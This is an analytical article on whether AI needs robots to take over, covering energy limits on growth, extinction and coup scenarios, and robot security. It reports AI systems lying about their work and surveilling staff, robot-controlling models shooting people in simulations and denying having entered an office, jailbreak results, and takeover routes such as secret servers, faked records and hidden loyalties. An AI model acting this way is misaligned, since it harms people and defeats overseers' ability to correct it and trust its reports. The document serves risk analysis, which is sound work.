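A solar-powered industry can't grow faster than its panels repay the energy used to make them. Energy payback time measures how long that takes. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, which gives

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time

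The factor of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time can be shorter than the payback time because new panels start producing energy before the old ones have produced as much as it took to make them. The limit assumes all the energy goes into making more panels, so a real economy would grow more slowly.

The payback times below come from the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

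| Power system | Payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels in today's solar farms | About 1 year | 8 months |
| A complete solar power sector, built with current technology | 1.6 years | 13 months |
| Minimal future design, with storage and 1,000 km power lines | 10 days | 7 days |

Current solar technology therefore rules out doubling in days or weeks, however capable the robots are. Binder calculates that a fully electrified economy running on it would take at least 1.4 years to double. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, since power generation now recovers the energy put into it in about a month. But building an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate.

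The minimal design for a solar panel is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square meter, that robots would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It would last one year, compared with 25 for a modern panel, which is enough because in such a fast-growing economy a panel needs to work only long enough to help make its replacements. Iron-air batteries would store energy for the night.

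Counting construction delays and the energy needed to build the factories raises the shortest doubling time from 7 days to 16. Across several versions of the design, Binder gets doubling times from about ten days to a month. The technology is unproven. Companies haven't produced the light-absorbing layers on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. Cesium and iodine would run short at about 100 terawatts, a few doublings above current world power use, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid cesium.

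This makes Forethought's claim of doubling in weeks conceivable with much better technology, but it makes the claim of doubling in days much harder to support. Davidson and Hadshar base the claim on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. But neither species has to build its own energy supply, because plants have already collected the energy in their food. Some algae collect their own energy and double within hours, but they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Binder can't rule out that energy production could double in several days if tiny machines did everything locally, without power lines.

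Energy also limits the final number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that Earth could support 100 trillion humanoids if 5% of its sunlight powered them at 100 watts each. That would take 10,000 terawatts, more than the 6,000 terawatts that Binder's panels would produce if they covered all the land on Earth. The robots would use all of that power, leaving none for the factories.

### More robots, more AI

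An industrial explosion would speed up AI development, because robots could build chip plants, data centers and power stations. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three ways AI could accelerate its own development. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or expand the whole industry that makes and powers chips. Only the last, which the paper calls a full-stack intelligence explosion, needs robots.

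Suppose chips double in performance per dollar every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year. A fixed budget would then buy about 2.8 times as much useful computation each year. If robots also doubled the output of chips and data centers every year, the total supply of useful computation would grow about 5.7-fold each year. The extra computing power could run more AI researchers, who could design better robots and factories and so reduce r.

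This loop would probably start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, energy production takes four to five years to double for the first time, and data centers would compete for that energy with the steelworks and machine shops that the robots need. Software can improve without any of this, so AI could advance a long way before robots contributed much. Robots would matter more if AI research ran short of computing power, because only physical expansion could relieve the shortage.

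A full-stack explosion could also involve different countries. Forethought expects progress in AI software and chip technology to favor the United States and its chip-industry partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If growth depended on heavy industry and permissive rules, the Gulf states and China, which already dominates humanoid production, would have a larger role.

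## Whether an AI needs robots to take over

A hostile AI might not have to wait for robots that build robots, because billions of people can already do physical work. Whether it would need robots at all depends on what it was trying to achieve. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers said publicly that there was some chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave experts' two main fears as people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Either could lead to three very different outcomes:

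- Mass harm: AI kills a very large number of people or wrecks the systems they depend on, even if someone shuts it down soon afterwards.
- Lasting control: AI systems take over in the sense defined earlier. People may survive, and many may go on working.
- Extinction that the AI survives: every human dies and the AI keeps running.

| Outcome | Could people do the physical work? | Does the AI need robots? |
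|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Yes, and some might not know what they were helping with | No |
| Lasting control | Yes, as long as the AI can pay, deceive or force enough of them | Probably not at first |
| Extinction that the AI survives | Only until they die | Yes, or another technology that does the same work |

Robots would make all three outcomes easier, particularly if the AI could hijack fleets that people had already bought. But mass harm doesn't depend on them, because software alone can disrupt networks and power grids. In a crisis exercise by RAND, participants had to advise the US president on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The scenario's starting point didn't require robots, though the exercise isn't evidence that such an attack is likely. It is harder to judge whether an AI would need robots to take control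 or cause extinction.

### The case that an AI doesn't need a body

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, makes the case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that AI systems can do any remote intellectual job about as well as a skilled person, and that for some unspecified reason they coordinate against humanity. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack Earth using only the internet.

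The size of this population depends on the cost of computing. Training an AI takes far more calculation than running it, so the computing power that trained one AI could run many copies:

copies running for a year = training operations / (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run billions more.

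The training figure is his assumption for an AI that arrives around 2036, and a smaller figure would give a much smaller population. For example, the same formula gives about 1.6 million copies of a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train, has 100 billion active parameters and produces ten tokens a second. That many copies could do a great deal of damage, but they would not outnumber humanity.

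People could still switch off the data centers. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to first seek an "AI headquarters", his term for property and servers that nobody will shut down. They could recruit human allies with money, lies, threats or a sincere promise of good treatment once AI is in charge. The allies would rent the buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Or the AIs could exploit security holes in their developer's computers and fake the records to appear to be doing their assigned work.

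Robots appear late in this scenario. From their headquarters, the AIs could build factories and military equipment, research weapons, or help manufacture robots that they could secretly access. Karnofsky therefore argues that an AI could start without bodies and acquire them later. He doesn't claim that it could hold power forever without them.

Karnofsky argues that companies' and governments' own AI systems wouldn't protect them if those systems were coordinating with the attackers. Much of his argument depends on the assumption that they would be. If even a few capable systems stayed loyal and reported what they saw, the attackers would find it much harder to rent buildings and recruit people in secret.

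Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They also recall that when OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model hadn't tried to win their loyalty. If an AI did want robots, it could hack them or trick their owners, and companies might even hand it a fleet. The longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be to take over.

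Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might not need robots. A couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough, presumably because the AI could use them to develop something more powerful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei also describes powerful AI as having no body, but able to order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions and control existing laboratory equipment through a computer.

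The essay *Contra EY* disputes how quickly this could work. Until an AI has built its new technology, people must do its experiments, and people are slow, make mistakes and need sleep. The AI would also need very specific data about the machines it wanted to build, which it couldn't get from experiments on other subjects. The work could take years and many laboratories, and somebody might notice. This objection is persuasive against a takeover that begins with one small order to a laboratory, but weaker against an AI that can wait or that works for a company whose business is running such experiments.

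### People as hands for AI

AI agents began hiring people for physical work in 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI behaves in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco that April and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna worked out that it needed human staff, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone.

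Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent at Andon Labs' café recruited a barista in the same way, from the advertisement to the job offer. But Andon Labs formally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could employ people without a human company's backing.

Luna was also a poor manager. It made mistakes with work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna lied about what it had done, watched its employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. These failures are weak evidence of what later models could do, and the more lasting result is that applicants accepted jobs from an AI.

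The website RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, offers agents a larger pool of workers, with more than 787,000 profiles listed. An agent can use it to find someone to collect a package or inspect a shopfront, and the payment is held in escrow. Semafor reported that one agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. It connected the site to warnings that AI could become dangerous by paying people.

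There is much less work than these profiles suggest. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites WIRED's count of more than 518,000 sign-ups in mid-February but just over 11,000 jobs, or about 47 people for each job. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes working on the site for two days and earning nothing. People can post jobs too, so it is unknown how many came from AI agents. The company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator lists more substantial uses, including an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies.

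An AI can sometimes get people to do things without paying them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another whose output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

All of this work has so far been harmless, and most of it has been unskilled. It doesn't show that people would knowingly help with something dangerous. But Coefficient Giving's argument about human refusal depends on people being able to tell what they are part of, which is difficult when each person does only a small job. A courier who delivers one of ten boxes has no reason to ask what is in the others. Human refusal is still a good check on plans that need experts, because a biologist or a power engineer is more likely to recognize what a task is for.

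### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, three RAND researchers studied whether and how an AI could kill every human, without considering whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on robots and general AI, summarizes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

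| Scenario | Conclusion | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Catastrophic, but some people would probably survive | Little, since the AI would act through deception or computer networks |
| Engineered pathogens | The researchers couldn't rule out extinction | Laboratory work, release and reaching isolated survivors |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A real extinction threat, but how AI would bring it about is unclear | Chemical production on an industrial scale |

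The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions couldn't reach everyone because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland.

Disease also tends to leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them.

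The pathogen scenario also shows most clearly when an AI would need robots. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the AI would need "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics". People could help at first, but as they died, the power stations and networks that the AI runs on would almost certainly shut down while it still had to reach the survivors.

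In the climate scenario, an AI would secretly arrange the production of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons could make the planet uninhabitable. That is less than the world's annual plastic production, but making it would still require a large chemical industry. Producing 300 megatons over ten years, for example, would mean making 30 megatons a year without any government questioning it.

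The study found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't discover the plan;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four requirements were missing, but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. The last requirement seems less necessary in the climate scenario than in the others. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might succeed without robots if it could hide the factories for long enough.

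The study's main limit is that it covers only three known methods. A more capable AI might invent others, which human researchers can't assess in advance. The AI might also combine methods, and the researchers acknowledge that a less deadly pathogen could be enough if nuclear weapons then struck the survivors. They give no probability of extinction. Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

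Extinction is also a much more demanding goal than control. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that gained lasting control in a similar way could take decades to do whatever it did next, so the difficulty of killing everyone quickly would no longer protect people. But Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI without robots would need people who stayed loyal to do this.

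### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026) proposes a forecasting milestone that also centers on the ability to run without human maintainers. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and supporting industry, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this to "artificial general intelligence", which people define so loosely that they disagree about whether it already exists.

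| Stage | What the machines would have to do |
|---|---|
| Staying on | Maintain and eventually replace power stations, the grid, chips and buildings |
| First new copies | Make their software more efficient, until there is nothing left to gain |
| Raw materials | Mine very pure quartz and other minerals |
| Chips | Turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits with lithography machines, which print patterns using light |
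| Expansion | Construct data centers and new sources of power |
| Long-term survival | Replace scarce materials, cope with their own heat and pollution, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms |

Today's AI depends on people for all its physical work. People drive the delivery trucks and replace failing servers, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in an earlier essay. A reader commenting on the essay at Understanding AI proposed banning humanoid and other robots that can do work only people can do now, partly to ensure that computers still need people to maintain them. The reader conceded that other countries might develop such robots anyway.

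The definition requires the machines to be in place, not just possible to build. If an AI could operate a power station perfectly, but the station had only human workers when they all died, the AI might not be able to build robots before the electricity ran out. Cotra considers this a minor distinction because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work within about two years of it becoming possible. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are essential.

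An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon stop running. A hostile AI that still depends on people therefore has a reason to keep them alive, provided it plans ahead, understands its own weaknesses and wants to continue existing. An AI that misjudged what it needed might kill them anyway.

Coefficient Giving extends this argument to lasting takeovers in general, but Cotra is more cautious. She thinks AI systems could plausibly gain firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. They could also force or trick people into building the infrastructure that would later make the systems independent. She therefore warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before taking safety measures. Signs that an AI was trying to become less dependent on people could serve as an earlier warning.

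### How many people the machines would still need

Cotra expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. These can be defined by how many people an AI population still needs and by how much those people must know, since an AI with enough expertise could tell untrained workers what to do. One of her examples is an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them.

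She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If the figure were 30 million, it would have to halve almost 15 times to reach 1,000, or about once every eight months to get there within ten years.

The number of workers an AI needs matters because people can refuse, organize and sabotage. Suppose one worker in a thousand would risk their life to stop a hostile AI. A workforce of 30 million would include 30,000 such people, but a workforce of 1,000 would include only one. The larger workforce would also need farmers, doctors and some kind of functioning society, while an AI could guard and feed 1,000 people in a single compound. Cotra says in her debate with Lee that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough for a takeover.

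Lee partly agrees. He thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them. Forethought also expects AI-directed labor to arrive before robots do, because it requires no progress in robotics. But Lee hopes and believes people wouldn't put up with such a society, which he thinks would need tens of millions of them.

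Weak robots therefore make it hard for an AI to cause human extinction and survive, but they are only partial protection against lasting control by an AI. An AI that controlled enough weapons, money and information might keep millions of people working, as human dictators have done. It would remain vulnerable to a revolt until robots could replace most of those workers.

### When Cotra and Lee expect self-sufficient AI

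Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about when AI could manage without people. They debated the question in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, with Clara Collier as moderator. The table combines their answers from that debate with the dates in Cotra's January post.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date | Within 5 years | About 20 years |
| Chance within 10 years | More than 50% | Much less than 10% (implied) |
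| Chance within 20 years | More than 50% (implied) | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Chance that it never happens | No figure given | 10–20% |

Cotra's forecast assumes that AI becomes much more intelligent while companies automate software and physical work in parallel. Lee's rests largely on his reporting about earlier robots. Around 2020, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later Starship was much bigger, but its robots were still far from common. He suspects that maintenance, engineering and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

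Lee doubts that any current humanoid comes close to the human hand's sense of touch and control of force. Cotra thinks robots' poor performance has more to do with their software, though she wants to learn more about touch. Binder offers some historical support for Cotra's view. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines for underwater construction and surgery. These machines lacked a human sense of touch, but people could do skilled work with them.

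The disagreement about robot hands may matter less than it appears. Lee says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

**Repair and scale.** Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if production were clearly doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs are fairly predictable once they begin, but said the time it takes to make a robot durable and easy to repair is not. He compared this to Waymo's self-driving software, which handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

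Factories could build enough robots to fit Cotra's forecast. If they make about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and output doubles every year, they will have made about 14 million by the end of 2033 and 110 million by the end of 2036. Even if every robot lasted only one year, about 55 million would be in use at the end of 2036, so durability affects the size of a growing fleet less than one might expect. Lee's economic point still holds, because customers won't pay for that growth if each robot costs more to repair than its work is worth.

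Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra replies that AI systems could learn this know-how before any catastrophe, because companies would profit from training them on it. Cotra also suggests they might become so good at learning that they could work from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error. Lee questions how much companies would profit, because if human labor isn't what limits a chip plant's output, automation would save wages but produce few extra chips. Cotra and Collier answer that demand for AI chips already strains the main manufacturer, TSMC, and that automation could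 help companies open more plants where trained workers are scarce.

Companies have started to buy this kind of knowledge for ordinary work. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they do housework. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that customers get free repairs while wearable sensors record the work. This supports Cotra's first reply for common trades. Chip plants are a harder case because their owners guard their methods and a rare fault may not occur while anyone is recording.

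If the AI put off learning to make chips until after the catastrophe, it would also have to succeed before its existing chips failed, while keeping the power on with whatever robots it already had.

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. For example, a robot bolted to a factory floor doesn't need legs if a person puts a box of parts beside it. The tasks left for people are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

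Suppose the AI's industry has 100,000 sites and each needs one person on call at all times. Covering a 168-hour week with 40-hour shifts takes just over four people, so the industry needs more than 400,000 people even if each has only minutes of work a day. This is Lee's strongest argument, because it explains how robots could become very good without bringing the number of essential people close to zero.

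Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these leftover tasks. She points to computer work, where engineers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialized programs. Language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, because their training was broad. If robots develop the same way, nobody will have to automate the mine in Chile separately. The comparison is plausible, but language models could learn from existing text, and unlike robots, they don't have to be transported to the mine.

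Cotra also doesn't think robots are the only route. A superintelligent AI might direct research that produced tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and she finds it hard to be confident that the chance of this is low. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks the new technology could take decades to develop. He says that although aircraft outperform birds in some respects, nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

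**What would change their minds.** Cotra would predict a later date if general-purpose robotics stopped improving over the next few years, or if robots and other machines didn't take over more of the work behind AI. She wants data on the quality of robot hands and the production of humanoids, and a detailed map of the jobs that people still do at chip plants and power stations. Lee is watching the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. If their number rose rapidly, he would see that as a sign he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

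Humanoid production has roughly doubled every six months, and Lee said this kind of growth would count against his view. But he was thinking of humanoids that replace a growing share of the workforce. Only about 18% of humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, so production growth doesn't yet meet his test. Google DeepMind's new robot models more clearly meet Cotra's test, since they show that general-purpose robotics has not stagnated.

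## Robots used against people by attackers, rulers or a rogue AI

A criminal, a government or an AI system that wants a large number of robots can build them, buy them or take over other people's. Taking them over is the fastest option because robots of the same model usually run the same software, so an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. An attacker could also use the maker's update system, which already reaches every connected machine.

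Suppose a country has a million robots, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any particular one. If every robot ran different software, the attacker would take over about 10,000 a year, at scattered times and places. If they all ran the same software, the attacker would take over none in 99 years out of 100 and all million in the other year. The yearly average is the same, but police and repair firms could cope with 10,000 separate incidents far more easily than with a million at once. A few years without a takeover would also be weak evidence that a fleet with shared software was safe.

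An AI system could use a shared flaw much as a person would, but it might not need one. If a company ran its robots on a model with hostile aims of its own, the model would control the fleet from the day of delivery, and encryption would not keep it out.

### The Unitree flaw

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up robots from the Chinese company Unitree. It affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, the G1 and the H1. An attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot, which could then hack other robots nearby without further human help. The researchers said they went public because Unitree had stopped answering them. Unitree later said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out the updates.

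Bluetooth's short range limits this kind of attack. It could spread quickly through a warehouse or a rental depot, where dozens of robots stand close together, but a household robot may never come near another one. An attack through a flaw in an update server would not have this limit. The security company Alias Robotics also found that a G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. This shows that an owner may not know about every connection the robot makes, though it doesn't prove that anyone could steer the robot from those servers.

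### RAND's threat table

Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as a disloyal employee, because the victim has already let it into the building. Their RAND paper sorts the possible harms by who controls the robots and how severe the harms would be. It leaves out robots that an enemy state might build and send into battle.

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
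|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking someone and their family, extortion | Occasional assaults | One attack with mass casualties | – |
| An organized group | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| A hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

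Robots would attract criminals because the person giving the orders runs less risk of injury or arrest. The empty cell reflects an assumption that one person can't cause a catastrophe, which may be too optimistic. The RAND researchers also expect general AI to make large-scale hacking easier, and they imagine AI agents that can be hired to hijack robots. One person who hired such an agent might be able to do what now takes an organization.

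In their worst example, a state or a rogue AI uses robots, driverless vehicles and drones to attack fuel storage around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. Recovery could be slow if robots had taken over much of the repair work, because trained people would be scarce and nobody would trust the robots until investigators had found out what went wrong.

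The researchers prefer specialized robots, which give a hijacker fewer abilities to misuse. They borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a designer leaves out any ability the job doesn't require. For example, a robot that never needs to pick anything up shouldn't have hands.

This argument is good on the variety of harm a robot can do but weaker on how severe that harm would be. The port attack relies heavily on trucks, trains and drones, which are specialized machines. A two-ton car moving at 15 meters per second has 225,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 60-kilogram humanoid walking at one meter per second has 30. Driverless cars and large drones are therefore the more serious targets for now, especially since most of today's humanoids perform, greet visitors or collect data.

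### Do language models refuse to do harm?

An attacker who can't break into a robot may still be able to get it to do something harmful by asking its AI. Chatbots refuse many dangerous requests but can be tricked, and Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that robots inherit this weakness from the language models that control them. The harmful tasks in that research include setting off explosives and deliberately hitting people.

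Lindahl (2025) described a study that tested language models in everyday settings, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home. The researchers drew some of the harmful tasks from FBI reports on abuse involving technology, such as stalking with location tags and hidden cameras. Some requests stated the harm explicitly and others only implied it. Every model failed, and the researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

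In September 2026 Robocurve published RoboHarm, a more recent test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots. The researchers repeatedly asked each model to do five hazardous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, each model faced each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. This pattern looks more like a learned objection to a specific task than general caution.

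Press reports gave a higher figure of 97%. Downing (2026) used it in the headline *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, but it can't be the rate across all the trials, because refusals alone made up 7% of them. In *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, Leong (2026) wrote "up to 97%", which suggests that this was the highest rate for any one model.

RoboHarm probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A model that recognizes a doll may reasonably treat stabbing it as harmless. MolmoAct2 is also a vision-language-action model, and its developers may never have trained it to refuse. But mixing bleach with the wrong chemical is dangerous however the model interprets the scene.

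Models can also use violence without being told to. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested five models on delivering a package with a simulated robot that had a gun among its tools. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

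The difference between models is encouraging, because it suggests that developers can train this behavior out. But 30 runs are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that shoots someone in one run out of 20, on average, would have about a 21% chance of shooting no one in 30 runs. The models may also have detected that the robot was not real.

Robots' reports of what they did may be unreliable too. In the simulations that Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed to bring out failures, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. To find out whether somebody had misused a robot, an investigator would need records that the model can't edit.

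### Why chatbot safeguards fall short

Two large surveys from 2026 help explain these results. Feng and colleagues point out that text safeguards check an instruction's wording but not whether the resulting movement is safe. For example, an instruction to put a pan down on a table contains nothing harmful, but following it could injure a child whose hand is there. They recommend checking each planned action against physical limits as well as against the model's values. They also find that companies concentrate on precision and cost, and often add security as an afterthought.

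*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and finds that each ability a robot gains gives attackers something new to target. Attackers can fool a robot that only sees by altering images. If the robot also plans, they can talk it into unsafe plans, and if it has a lasting memory, they can feed it false memories that keep affecting what it does. The survey identifies three neglected problems: robots combine information from different sensors in fragile ways, their planning becomes unstable when someone tricks the model, and nobody knows how far people can trust them in open-ended situations.

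The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, GRASP Lab, reached a similar view of chatbot training. Its *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarizes a *Science Robotics* paper by researchers who think efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robots.

### Google's results

Google DeepMind has published some of the most detailed safety figures of any robot developer. In November 2026, it released ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. ASIMOV-Jailbreak is an open benchmark that tests whether a robot's AI resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. The company reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these requests, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model from July.

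Argon is a general model that helped to speed up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5 through simulation, and the 99.5% is not a score for Gemini Robotics 2.5 itself. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not present the figure as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak either. Google DeepMind does describe Gemini Robotics 2.5 as safer, alongside claims about its dexterity and reliability.

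Even if 99.5% of attempts failed, a patient attacker could still succeed. An attacker who tried 200 different tricks, each with an independent 0.5% chance of working, would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked. That trick would probably work on every robot that ran the same model.

Google DeepMind has also worked on preventing accidents. In July, it introduced a second benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's AI deals with uncertainty (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google reported that after ER 2 stops a robot for someone nearby, the robot resumes work only once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system," so a factory still needs a separate device that stops the robot when the model fails to notice someone.

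### Forces that can't refuse

A government that wants to misuse robots can buy them and give the orders openly, so it doesn't have to hack them. Soldiers and police have often stopped abusive governments by refusing orders, and robot forces could remove this protection. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

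In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb delivered by a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. An officer who steers a robot can still refuse an order to kill, but an official who could send a thousand robots that don't need officers would not depend on their cooperation.

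Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every test, enter service and later carry out a coup.
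- A small group could have sole use of AI that far exceeds everyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons.

Robots matter most for the first two. Past coups often needed only a small part of the army, as long as the rest stood aside, so an army might become vulnerable well before robots replace most of its soldiers. Secret loyalties are more speculative, but Li and colleagues cover a simpler version of the problem, in which an attacker trains a model to behave normally until it encounters a hidden trigger.

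Replacing people who might refuse orders with robots is more dangerous if the robots share software. Suppose a coup needs 20 units, each human commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. The coup would succeed about 12% of the time. If all 20 units were instead robots running one model with a 10% chance of refusing, the coup would succeed 90% of the time, because the units would all make the same choice.

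Robots would also help a ruler who was already in power. Perlo and colleagues expect that robots could give an authoritarian government the means to watch people constantly and the physical force to act on what it learns. A robot can follow people into places that have no fixed cameras, including their homes.

### Objections to the coup argument

One objection is that robots could be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. Soldiers have obeyed many such orders, while developers could train every robot to follow the law. As an illustration, a model with a 90% chance of refusing would stop nine coups out of ten. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that military AI should follow the law and refuse to help with coups. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and a test may not detect this. Generals may also resist buying weapons that could refuse orders in a war.

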